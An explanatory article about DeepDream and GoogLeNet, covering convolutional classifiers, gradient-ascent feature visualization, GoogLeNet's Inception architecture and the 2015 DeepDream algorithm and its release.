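# DeepDream and how GoogLeNet became the default network for visualization research

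## How an image classifier works and how an image can be changed to excite it

DeepDream is a technique for altering pictures with an image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels such as "banana" or "school bus" to photographs. A program measures which patterns the classifier detects in a picture, changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier detects them more strongly, and repeats. Clouds that look a little like birds turn into detailed birds, and horizons fill with towers and pagodas. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented the technique in *Inceptionism*, a June 18 post on Google's research blog.

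Their best-known images came from GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier built by Google researchers in 2014 and described in *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015). For about six years afterwards, researchers at Google Brain (one of Google's AI research groups) and OpenAI kept using GoogLeNet to study what the individual parts of a classifier detect. Their work depends on two calculations, one from the pixels to a label and the other from some part of the network back to the pixels.

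### From pixels to a label

A digital color image is an array of numbers. *Lecture 5*, a set of slides from a Stanford computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses a picture of 32 by 32 pixels as its example. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture has 3,072 numbers. A classifier passes those numbers through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new array from the one before it, and returns one score per category.

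Most layers in the classifiers of the 2010s perform a convolution. The layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the array. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, called the bias. The filter in the Stanford example spans 5 by 5 pixels and all three colors, so each result is a sum of 75 products plus the bias. The filter fits into a 32-by-32 picture at 28 by 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 map of results. The results tend to be high where the image patch resembles the pattern of the weights.

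A layer has many filters, and it stacks their maps: six filters give an array of 28 by 28 by 6. Each filter together with its map is a channel. A channel is therefore one feature detector, applied at every position of the image, and its values are its activations. (Much of the literature calls a channel a "neuron" or a "unit". Strictly, a neuron is a channel at one position.)

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative result of the convolution with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to a single one.

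Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling divides a map into small blocks and keeps the largest value in each. In an example from Li and colleagues, pooling in 2-by-2 blocks reduces a 4-by-4 map with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 to a map with the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Pooling discards the exact position of each high value, which makes the network less sensitive to small shifts. It also makes each value in later layers depend on a larger area of the picture. Without pooling, a value in the first layer of 3-by-3 filters depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer depends on 5 by 5, and each further layer adds two pixels to the width. A network would need 112 such layers before one value depended on the full width of a 224-pixel picture, so designers shrink the maps between layers.

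### What training does to the weights

The weights start out as random numbers, and their final values depend on the training data. Nearly every network discussed here was trained on the subset of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, used for an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training photographs in the version used from 2012, spread over 1,000 classes with between 732 and 1,300 photographs each. The organizers collected the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. When the organizers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes.

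During training, a program runs photographs through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and combines the errors into one number, the loss. Backpropagation then works backward through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the network classifies well. The landmark was AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 contest. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives its error rate as 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up.

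Nobody specifies what each filter should detect, but some regularities still appear. Filters in the first layer often come to match edges at various angles and contrasts between opposing colors. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, channels in the middle layers respond to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last layers respond to entire buildings or trees.

Channels in the middle layers are harder to interpret because they need not correspond to any label. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a tool that shows every channel's activations live while a person moves in front of a webcam. The fifth convolutional layer of their network, a near copy of AlexNet, has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 map. Channel 151 responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class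 for faces. Their explanation is that training produced a face detector because faces are useful partial evidence for other classes. The list of labels is a poor guide to what a network contains, so researchers have to examine the channels directly.

### Climbing the gradient

One way to examine a channel is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most, called the channel's dataset examples. These are easy to obtain but can be ambiguous. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a channel whose top photograph shows a bird on a branch. From that photograph alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the channel detects birds or branches.

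The alternative is to construct an image for the channel. Backpropagation can supply derivatives with respect to the pixels just as it does with respect to the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe the procedure as close to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had already named it activation maximization. In its usual form it is a search for the image

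x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is the image, meaning all its pixel values together. The function a(x) is the activation under study, which may be the score of a class, a channel at one position, or a channel summed over all positions. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from some standard, for instance when its pixel values become extreme. The search itself is gradient ascent. Starting from random noise or a blank image, the program computes the gradient, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats:

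x(new) = x + ε · ( ∂a/∂x − ∂R/∂x )

The number ε sets the size of the step.

A channel with three pixels is enough to show one step. Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, its bias is −0.2, and the image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). The weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 0.5. A small increase in the first pixel raises the activation by twice as much, an increase in the second lowers it by an equal amount, and an increase in the third raises it by half as much. The gradient is therefore the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5). With ε = 0.1 and no penalty, the pixels change by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05. The last row of the table adds a penalty R(x) equal to half the sum of the squared pixel values.

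| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Starting image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After one step, no penalty | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.025 |
| After one step, with penalty | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.955 |

Without the penalty, each step adds another 0.525 to the activation and the pixel values grow forever. The penalty makes the image settle at (2, −1, 0.5), which is a picture of the filter. A pixel can be negative because such networks usually receive images with the average already subtracted. Erhan and colleagues observe the same thing in real first layers, where, among images of a fixed overall size, the one that activates a unit most is proportional to its filter.

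For units deeper in a network, the gradient depends on the current image rather than being a fixed list of weights, so the program has to recompute it at every step. This is because a ReLU passes the derivative back only where its input was positive, and max pooling passes it back only to the position that supplied the largest value. Gradient ascent also ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

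Optimizing an image without constraints often produces one that people can't recognize. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues start from a random image and change it to raise the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, with no penalty. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but to people it looks like colored static. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports the same problem for channels inside GoogLeNet, even with a carefully tuned step size. *Inceptionism* turned noise into a recognizable banana only after requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Every method that yields a readable picture imposes some such constraint, either as an explicit R(x) or as an operation such as a slight blur between steps, and much of the later progress came from finding better constraints.

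### Work before DeepDream

Algorithms that run a network backward to recover an input are older, but activation maximization as a way of studying single units dates from the 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. They used small networks without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, and rescaled the pixel values to a fixed overall magnitude after each step. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same picture for a given unit. That consistency broke down on 20-by-20-pixel patches, and they doubted that the method would work on large images, but had some hope for convolutional networks.

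In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford applied this method to convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They maximized the score of a class minus a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values. The resulting images show dog faces, fox ears and cup handles repeated across the frame. They used the raw score rather than the class's probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and maximizing it produced less clear images.

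In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) instead searched for an image whose activations in a chosen layer match those of a given photograph. To favor smooth patches, they penalized total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. They found that several layers retain almost photographic information about the original.

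In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search and, separately, gradient ascent to produce images that AlexNet assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognizable, but people could not see the assigned class in them. This result suggests that a high activation does not guarantee that an image shows what a channel responds to in ordinary photographs.

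None of these groups had settled on GoogLeNet. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network similar to AlexNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the copy of AlexNet that came with Caffe, a free software package. Nguyen and colleagues used the same copy in 2014, saying they chose it because AlexNet was widely known and a trained copy was public. Caffe also supplied a trained GoogLeNet, which they used only for a side experiment. AlexNet assigned the same label as GoogLeNet to just 20.7% of the fooling images evolved on GoogLeNet. Even two copies of one AlexNet-type design, differing only in their random starting weights, agreed on about 64% of such images. A researcher's findings may therefore depend a good deal on which network, and which trained copy, they study. AlexNet also remained in use, and the 2019 survey still uses a version of it, CaffeNet, for most of its demonstrations. With many trained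 classifiers available and AlexNet already established in this work, why did GoogLeNet become the network that researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI usually studied?

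## The structure of GoogLeNet

Szegedy and colleagues designed GoogLeNet to be as accurate as possible within a fixed limit on computation, which in most of their experiments was 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. (A multiply-add multiplies a number by a weight and adds the product to a running sum.) They wanted a network that people could run on large collections of pictures, or on devices with little memory, using a reasonable amount of computation.

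The computational budget mattered because the easiest way to improve a classifier is to enlarge it. Every filter in a layer needs weights for every channel of the layer before it, so doubling the number of channels throughout a network roughly quadruples both the weights and the multiplications. A larger network is also more likely to overfit, learning accidental details of the training photographs. GoogLeNet reduces both problems with a repeated building block, the Inception module. The module's name comes partly from an earlier paper, *Network in Network*, and partly from the internet meme "we need to go deeper".

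### The layers before the first module

The input is a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels with the average subtracted. The first layer moves 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the picture two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which produces maps of 112 by 112. Zeros added around the border let the filters reach the edge of the picture. Max pooling then halves the width and height of the maps to 56 by 56. Two more convolutions follow, one with 64 filters of size 1 by 1 and one with 192 filters of size 3 by 3, and a second max pooling reduces the maps to 28 by 28.

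The result is a 28 by 28 by 192 array, which holds 150,528 numbers. The original picture had the same number of values, but they were arranged as three colors at each of 50,176 positions instead of 192 features at each of 784 positions.

The second and third convolutions together hold under 2% of the network's weights but use almost a quarter of its 1.5 billion multiply-adds, because the network applies those weights at 3,136 positions. Szegedy and colleagues started using Inception modules only after these layers, to save memory during training.

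### Inside module 3a

An Inception module sends the same input through four parallel branches and stacks their outputs. Three of the branches end in convolutions of different sizes (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5), so the module can detect patterns at several scales. The fourth applies max pooling. All four preserve the input's height and width so that their outputs can be stacked.

The module uses 1-by-1 convolutions to reduce computation. A 1-by-1 filter calculates a weighted sum of the channels at a single position. Sixteen such filters turn 192 numbers per position into 16, and a 5-by-5 convolution on 16 channels takes far less computation than one on 192. Szegedy and colleagues call this step a reduction.

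The first module, 3a, receives the 192 channels described above. The number of weights in a convolution, excluding biases, is its filter area times its input channels times its output channels. The 5-by-5 branch, for example, has 1 × 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights in its reduction and 25 × 16 × 32 = 12,800 in its 5-by-5 convolution. The last column of the table gives what the count would be if the 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 filters worked directly on all 192 channels.

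| Branch of 3a | Steps | Output channels | Weights | Weights without reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 192 → 64 | 64 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| 3 by 3 | 192 → 96 by 1-by-1, then 96 → 128 | 128 | 18,432 + 110,592 = 129,024 | 221,184 |
| 5 by 5 | 192 → 16 by 1-by-1, then 16 → 32 | 32 | 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872 | 153,600 |
| Pooling | 3-by-3 max pooling, then 192 → 32 by 1-by-1 | 32 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
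| Total | | 256 | 163,328 | 393,216 |

The reductions cut the weights of the 3-by-3 branch by 42%, those of the 5-by-5 branch by 90%, and those of the whole module by 58%. The program uses each weight once at each of the 784 positions, so computation falls by the same 58%, from 308 million multiply-adds to 128 million.

In the pooling branch, the 1-by-1 convolution instead limits how many channels the module outputs. Without it, the branch would pass on all 192 input channels, and the module would output 416 channels instead of 256. The next module would pass on all 416 and add its own. With the other branches unchanged, the ninth module would output 4,944 channels instead of 1,024.

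Reductions discard information. The 5-by-5 filters in 3a, for example, receive only 16 mixtures of the 192 channels. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that little is lost in practice, because activations at neighboring positions are strongly correlated and can be compressed before a layer combines them. They attribute much of GoogLeNet's original gain to its generous use of reductions.

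The reasoning behind the four branches is less secure. Szegedy and colleagues started from a theoretical result about building sparse networks, in which each unit connects to only a few others, by grouping units whose outputs correlate. They expected later modules to need a larger share of 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 filters, because abstract features are more spread out across a picture. The finished network does not follow this pattern consistently. These filters supply 62.5% of the output channels in module 3a, 67% in 4d and only 50% in the last module. Szegedy and colleagues themselves doubted whether the network's success could be credited to their guiding principles.

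### Nine modules and their channels

The nine modules are named 3a, 3b, 4a, 4b, 4c, 4d, 4e, 5a and 5b. The number changes whenever a max-pooling layer halves the maps, and the letter gives the order within each group. Many later publications put "mixed" in front, as in mixed3a. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses both forms. In the "mixed" scheme, the three convolutions before the modules are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. A channel address joins a layer name to a number, so mixed4c:447 identifies one of the 512 channels of module 4c.

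The weights in the following table follow from the filter sizes and branch widths that Szegedy and colleagues published.

| Layer | Map size | Output channels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (7 by 7) | 112 × 112 | 64 | 9,408 |
| conv2d1 (1 by 1) | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4,096 |
| conv2d2 (3 by 3) | 56 × 56 | 192 | 110,592 |
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 163,328 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 388,096 |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 375,552 |
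| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 448,512 |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 509,440 |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 604,672 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 867,328 |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 1,042,432 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 1,442,816 |
| Final linear layer | 1 × 1 | 1,000 class scores | 1,024,000 |

The first five layers have 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 channels. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI sorted exactly these channels into families. All twelve layers before the class scores have 5,808 channels, of which 5,488 come from the nine modules. These totals exclude another 1,472 channels inside the modules, between the reductions and the larger convolutions.

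The weights add up to 6,990,272. The biases, one for each filter and each class score, add another 8,280, for a total of 6,998,552 parameters. Wolfram's *Inception V1 Trained on ImageNet Competition Data* lists exactly the same number for its copy of the network. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* gives a smaller figure, 5 million, and the original paper says GoogLeNet has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, which also implies about 5 million. Neither claim fits the published layer sizes, and the true ratio is closer to nine.

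The usual count of 22 layers in GoogLeNet includes only the layers with weights along a single path from input to output: three convolutions, two in each of nine modules, and the final linear layer. Including the pooling layers brings the total to 27. Counting every convolution in every branch gives 57 convolutions, plus the linear layer.

### From the last module to the class scores

Module 5b produces 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. Global average pooling replaces each map with its average, which leaves one number per channel. A linear layer calculates each of the 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of those 1,024 numbers, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

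This ending is a large part of why the network has so few parameters. AlexNet and VGG-16 end in fully connected layers, where every output has a separate weight for every input value. VGG-16 is a 16-layer network from Oxford that also competed in 2014. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes its three fully connected layers, which have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs and hold about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters. Attaching a layer with 4,096 outputs directly to GoogLeNet's last maps would require 205 million weights, about 29 times as many as the whole network has.

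Switching to average pooling also raised the share of pictures whose top-scoring label was correct by about 0.6 percentage points. Szegedy and colleagues still needed dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training to limit overfitting. They applied it to 40% of the 1,024 averages.

### The two auxiliary classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues worried that a network this deep would be hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, and in a long chain the product can shrink until the early layers receive almost no signal. To counter this, they attached two small extra classifiers to the outputs of modules 4a and 4d. Each consists of an average-pooling layer, a 1-by-1 convolution with 128 filters, a fully connected layer with 1,024 outputs, 70% dropout and a final layer that predicts the same 1,000 classes. During training, they multiplied each classifier's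 loss by 0.3 and added it to the main loss, so the middle of the network received derivatives by a shorter route.

The two side branches together have about 6.4 million weights, nearly as many as the rest of the network. People discard the branches when they use the trained network to classify pictures, and the count of 7 million excludes them. Some trained copies keep them. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which displays GoogLeNet's channels layer by layer, includes all three outputs in its diagram, as softmax0, softmax1 and softmax2.

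Later tests suggest that the auxiliary classifiers helped only slightly, and not for the intended reason. In control experiments, Szegedy and colleagues measured an effect of around 0.5%, and one classifier was enough to obtain it. The 2015 follow-up, "Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision", reports that training progressed almost identically with and without an auxiliary classifier until both networks were already accurate. Near the end, the network with the classifier reached a slightly higher accuracy. The paper argues that auxiliary classifiers act as a regularizer, which guards against overfitting.

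### The 2014 contest

GoogLeNet won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among its five highest-scoring guesses. The Oxford team came second with 7.32%.

The winning entry combined seven networks, one of them wider than the rest. By an oversight, all seven started from the same random weights, but they differed in how the program cropped and ordered the training pictures. Szegedy and colleagues ran each network on 144 crops of every picture and averaged the probabilities. That makes 1,008 runs per picture, or roughly 1.5 trillion multiply-adds, a thousand times their budget for a single run. One network had an error of 7.89% with 144 crops and 10.07% with a single crop.

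The last figure is the relevant one for visualization research, which studies one network at a time. By that measure, GoogLeNet was not clearly the best classifier of 2014, since Simonyan and Zisserman report that their best single network was more accurate than a single GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources.

### Two later inventions that GoogLeNet lacks

GoogLeNet, as Szegedy and colleagues described it, has neither batch normalization nor residual connections. These two techniques appeared within about fifteen months of the contest and made deep networks much easier to train. Most later image classifiers use at least one of them.

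Batch normalization keeps the activations of each channel in a steady range during training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, insert it between a convolution and its ReLU. For each channel, the program calculates the mean μ and variance σ² over all positions in a small batch of training pictures. It then replaces every value x with

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are two extra parameters per channel, and training adjusts them along with the weights. Once training ends, μ and σ² are fixed, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition.

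Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a modified Inception network with 13.6 million parameters, in which pairs of 3-by-3 convolutions replace the 5-by-5 ones. Without batch normalization, the network needed 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy of 72.2%. It reached the same accuracy in 13.3 million steps with batch normalization alone, and in 2.1 million with further changes to the training, including a higher learning rate. The 2014 GoogLeNet has an older step in its first layers, local response normalization, which has no trainable parameters and scales an activation down when nearby channels are strongly active at the same position.

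A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. If the layers in a block calculate F(x) from the input x, the block as a whole returns

y = F(x) + x

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft introduced these connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, with a family of networks called ResNets. They had found that adding layers could make a network worse, even on the pictures it was trained on. In their tests, a plain 34-layer network got 28.5% of pictures wrong on its first guess, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. Both the plain and residual networks used batch normalization, so it had not solved the problem by itself.

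An Inception module does not add its input to its output as a ResNet block does, though the two can look similar. He and colleagues describe the module as having a "shortcut branch" alongside deeper ones, but this branch has its own weights and a ReLU, and the module stacks the result next to the other outputs. The channels of 4c in GoogLeNet therefore depend on the picture only through the outputs of 4b. In a ResNet, a channel at the end of one block can carry a value largely unchanged from several blocks earlier.

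### GoogLeNet's size compared with other networks

The table compares GoogLeNet with three other widely used classifiers. The last three columns, except for GoogLeNet's parameter count, come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalog of downloadable networks. PyTorch lists 6.6 million parameters for its GoogLeNet because released copies differ in some details. The errors are for a single network tested on one crop of each image.

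| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 61.1 million | 0.7 billion | 20.9% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138.4 million | 15.5 billion | 9.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 7.0 million | 1.5 billion | 10.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.6 million | 4.1 billion | 7.1% |

GoogLeNet has by far the fewest parameters of the four networks, about a twentieth as many as VGG-16. It comes close to VGG-16 in accuracy with about a tenth of the computation. It is "mid-size" only in other respects, such as depth, with more layers than AlexNet or VGG-16 but fewer than half as many as ResNet-50.

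For someone who wants to look at every feature detector, the number of channels matters more than the number of parameters, because each channel needs its own image. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers, GoogLeNet has 5,808 by the count above, and the blocks of ResNet-50 have about 15,000 outputs. At ten seconds per image, a person could view every channel in GoogLeNet's nine modules in about 15 hours.

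## DeepDream: the objective, the algorithm and its release in 2015

GoogLeNet entered visualization research through one Google engineer's side project. Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. Miller, in *DeepDream*, reports that he studied neural networks under a company policy that let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on projects of their own. He too started with AlexNet. According to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, he used it just before DeepDream to make images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the results lacked resolution and detail. (The gallery sells these works, but it has no obvious reason to misstate which network produced them.)

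Both accounts date the breakthrough to the night of May 18, 2015, when Mordvintsev woke up and began to program. Miller describes the idea as a reversal of Mahendran and Vedaldi's work on inversion at Oxford. They had searched for an image that reproduces a photograph's activations in some layer, whereas Mordvintsev changed the photograph to increase those activations. In an early test on a picture of a kitten and a beagle, the kitten came out with extra eyes and dog-like features all over its body. Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had been attempting super-resolution, which adds plausible detail to an image: "It turns out it added some details, but not the ones I expected." Bailey reproduces an early image dated May 16, so the work probably took more than one night.

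Mordvintsev posted the results on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly. One image leaked to Reddit in June with only a caption crediting a computer, and Vice's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine* describes users arguing over whether a human artist had faked it. Mordvintsev published *Inceptionism* on June 18 with Christopher Olah, then an intern, and Mike Tyka, a software engineer. They named the technique after the Inception architecture, and one of the post's headings, "We must go deeper", repeats the meme behind the architecture's name.

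On July 1, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the name DeepDream when they released the code in *DeepDream*. The code is in an IPython notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads Caffe's trained GoogLeNet, one of several trained versions of the network.

### Why existing patterns grow

To make a DeepDream image, a person chooses a photograph and a layer but does not choose what should appear. The program tries to make the layer as a whole respond more strongly. Write aᵢ for each activation in the layer, counting every channel at every position. The DeepDream objective is the sum of their squares, and half of that sum is easier to differentiate:

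L = ½ · Σ aᵢ²

∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ

The derivative with respect to each activation is the activation itself. Backpropagation then carries these values down to the pixels:

∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

Each step changes the pixels in the direction that would increase the layer's activations, weighting each activation by its current value. One line in the notebook implements this by copying the layer's activations into the place where Caffe stores the layer's gradient. The notebook's stated goal is to maximize the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Maximizing the norm, the sum of squares or half that sum would produce the same picture, because their gradients point in the same direction and the program rescales the gradient anyway.

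A small example shows why squaring matters. Suppose that at one position in a cloud, a bird channel has an activation of 4, a dog channel 1 and a car channel 0. For simplicity, assume that the three channels depend on separate pixels and that each step raises an activation by a tenth of the objective's derivative with respect to it. The table gives the activations after ten steps under three objectives.

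| | Bird | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting photograph | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain sum of activations | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Activations weighted by their starting values | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepDream objective | 10.4 | 2.6 | 0 |

Maximizing the plain sum raises all three channels equally, so the bird's lead over the dog stays at 3 and even the car channel rises. Under the DeepDream objective, the lead grows to 7.8 because the larger an activation becomes, the more the next step increases it. The car channel stays at zero because a channel with zero activation contributes nothing to the gradient. In a real network, channels share pixels, so changes that strengthen the bird channel can also activate a channel that started at zero. This can produce patterns with no visible counterpart in the photograph.

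The third row of the table corresponds to a version that Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) proposed in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* and called caricaturization. It weights each activation by its value in the original photograph. Its first step points in the same direction as a DeepDream step. After that, its weights stay fixed, whereas the notebook recalculates its weights from the altered picture at each step. This feedback loop turns bird-like clouds into detailed birds.

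### The program step by step

Before it starts, the notebook edits Caffe's description of the network so that backpropagation continues all the way to the pixels. It also subtracts the average ImageNet color from the photograph. The default layer is the output of module 4c, with its 512 channels. One step of gradient ascent then goes as follows:

1. The program shifts the picture by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one.
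2. It runs the picture through the network as far as 4c and stops there.
3. It sets the gradient at 4c equal to the activations and runs backpropagation to the pixels.
4. It divides the pixel gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies it by 1.5, and adds the result to the picture.
5. It reverses the shift and cuts off any color values outside the range from 0 to 255.

The random shift, or jitter, compensates for the shrinking of the maps. By layer 4c, neighboring positions in a map lie 16 pixels apart in the picture, and without the shift, such a coarse grid would affect some pixels differently from others. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter from *Inceptionism* for their method. Their images for AlexNet's "tree frog" class had larger and crisper structures with jitter than without it.

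The normalization in the fourth operation makes each step change the color values by 1.5 on average, before any are cut off, whatever the layer. Without it, the steps would grow with the activations, and each layer would need its own step size. The notebook's constraints are the starting photograph, the jitter, the limit on color values, the small number of steps, and a procedure that works on several sizes of the picture in turn. It has no explicit penalty like those earlier researchers subtracted from the activation.

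The notebook calls these sizes octaves. By default, the program uses four, each 1.4 times as large as the one before, and takes ten steps at each. Its example is a photograph of clouds, 575 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The program shrinks the photograph three times, rounding to whole pixels, and begins with the smallest version. GoogLeNet was trained on pictures 224 pixels square, but the program can use other sizes because convolutions work at any size and it stops before the final layers, which need a fixed size.

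| Octave | Picture (height × width) | Map size at 4c | Most of the height that one 4c activation can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 × 373 | 13 × 23 | all of it |
| 2 | 294 × 522 | 18 × 32 | all of it |
| 3 | 411 × 731 | 25 × 45 | 73% |
| 4 | 575 × 1,024 | 36 × 64 | 52% |

The last column follows from GoogLeNet's filter sizes, which limit a 4c activation to an area 299 pixels wide. This area is the same in every octave, so it covers less of the scene as the picture grows. An animal that forms in the first octave is 2.7 times as large by the end, and the later octaves can fill its body with smaller animals, which gives the images their nested, fractal look.

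Between octaves, the program subtracts the unaltered photograph from the altered one. It enlarges only this difference, called "detail" in the notebook, and adds it to the next larger version of the photograph. Enlarging the whole altered picture instead would make the photograph blurrier with every octave. After 40 steps, animals fill the clouds, but the clouds have kept their outlines.

The notebook can also run the procedure repeatedly on its own output. It produces 100 frames, enlarging the center of the picture by about 5% after each one. By the last frame, it has magnified the middle of the original photograph about 160 times, and the sky is unrecognizable. Starting from random noise gives similar results. Some patterns appear more often than others, and Mordvintsev and his co-authors compare them to basins of attraction, states toward which a system tends to drift from many starting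 points.

A later version of the notebook lets a second picture, such as a photograph of flowers, guide the result. The program records the guide's activations in module 3b. For each position in the main picture, it finds the position in the guide whose activations match best and puts those activations into the gradient in place of the main picture's own. This produces different patterns without changing the network or its weights.

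### The effect of the layer

The choice of layer determines how complex the added patterns are. The notebook repeats the cloud example with a layer inside module 3b, the 32-channel reduction before its 5-by-5 filters. The added edges and textures make the photograph look like an impressionist painting. In *Inceptionism*, a lower layer adds brushstroke-like lines to a photograph of grazing antelopes. In July 2015, the blog PyImageSearch compared several layers on the same film stills and vacation photographs. The second convolution and the 3b reduction produced edge-like patterns, while 4c produced dogs, snails, birds and fish.

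This is partly because each activation depends on a limited area of the image. A value in the 3b reduction depends on at most 59 by 59 pixels, an area too small to contain most whole animals in a photograph of this size. The rest is due to training, which makes the detectors in later layers more complex.

### Class images, single channels and style transfer

People also use the name "deep dream" for other kinds of generated image. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that it sometimes refers to activation maximization for a single class, which *Inceptionism* presents separately. Unlike in DeepDream, a person picks the class, as with the banana in that post.

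Class images can reveal what a network has learned to associate with a label. When Mordvintsev and his co-authors generated images of dumbbells, every image also contained parts of a muscular arm. They suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. *Interactive Deep Neural Net Hallucinations* (317070, 2015) describes similar cases from VGG-16, which a group of programmers used for a live stream where viewers could request classes. The images of gondolas had Venice in the background, the spider webs had spiders, and the pizzas had distorted mouths. Both networks mixed objects with their usual surroundings despite having different designs, which suggests that the training photographs were the cause.

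A DeepDream picture is harder to interpret than an image made by maximizing a single channel, since all 512 channels of layer 4c contribute to it at once. If a snout appears, the picture does not show which channels produced it or whether any of them detects snouts specifically. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) draws the same distinction between DeepDream, which showed what was "interesting to the network", and later work, which showed what individual neurons do.

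Style transfer, which became popular soon afterwards, is easily confused with DeepDream. Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, recounts that Leon Gatys and colleagues in Tübingen published *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* after *Inceptionism*. Their program takes two pictures, such as a portrait and a painting, and searches for an image whose activations in the network's deep layers match the portrait's and whose channels correlate with one another as the painting's do. These targets are fixed, so the search can stop once the image is close to them, whereas DeepDream has no target and its patterns keep growing until the program runs out of steps.

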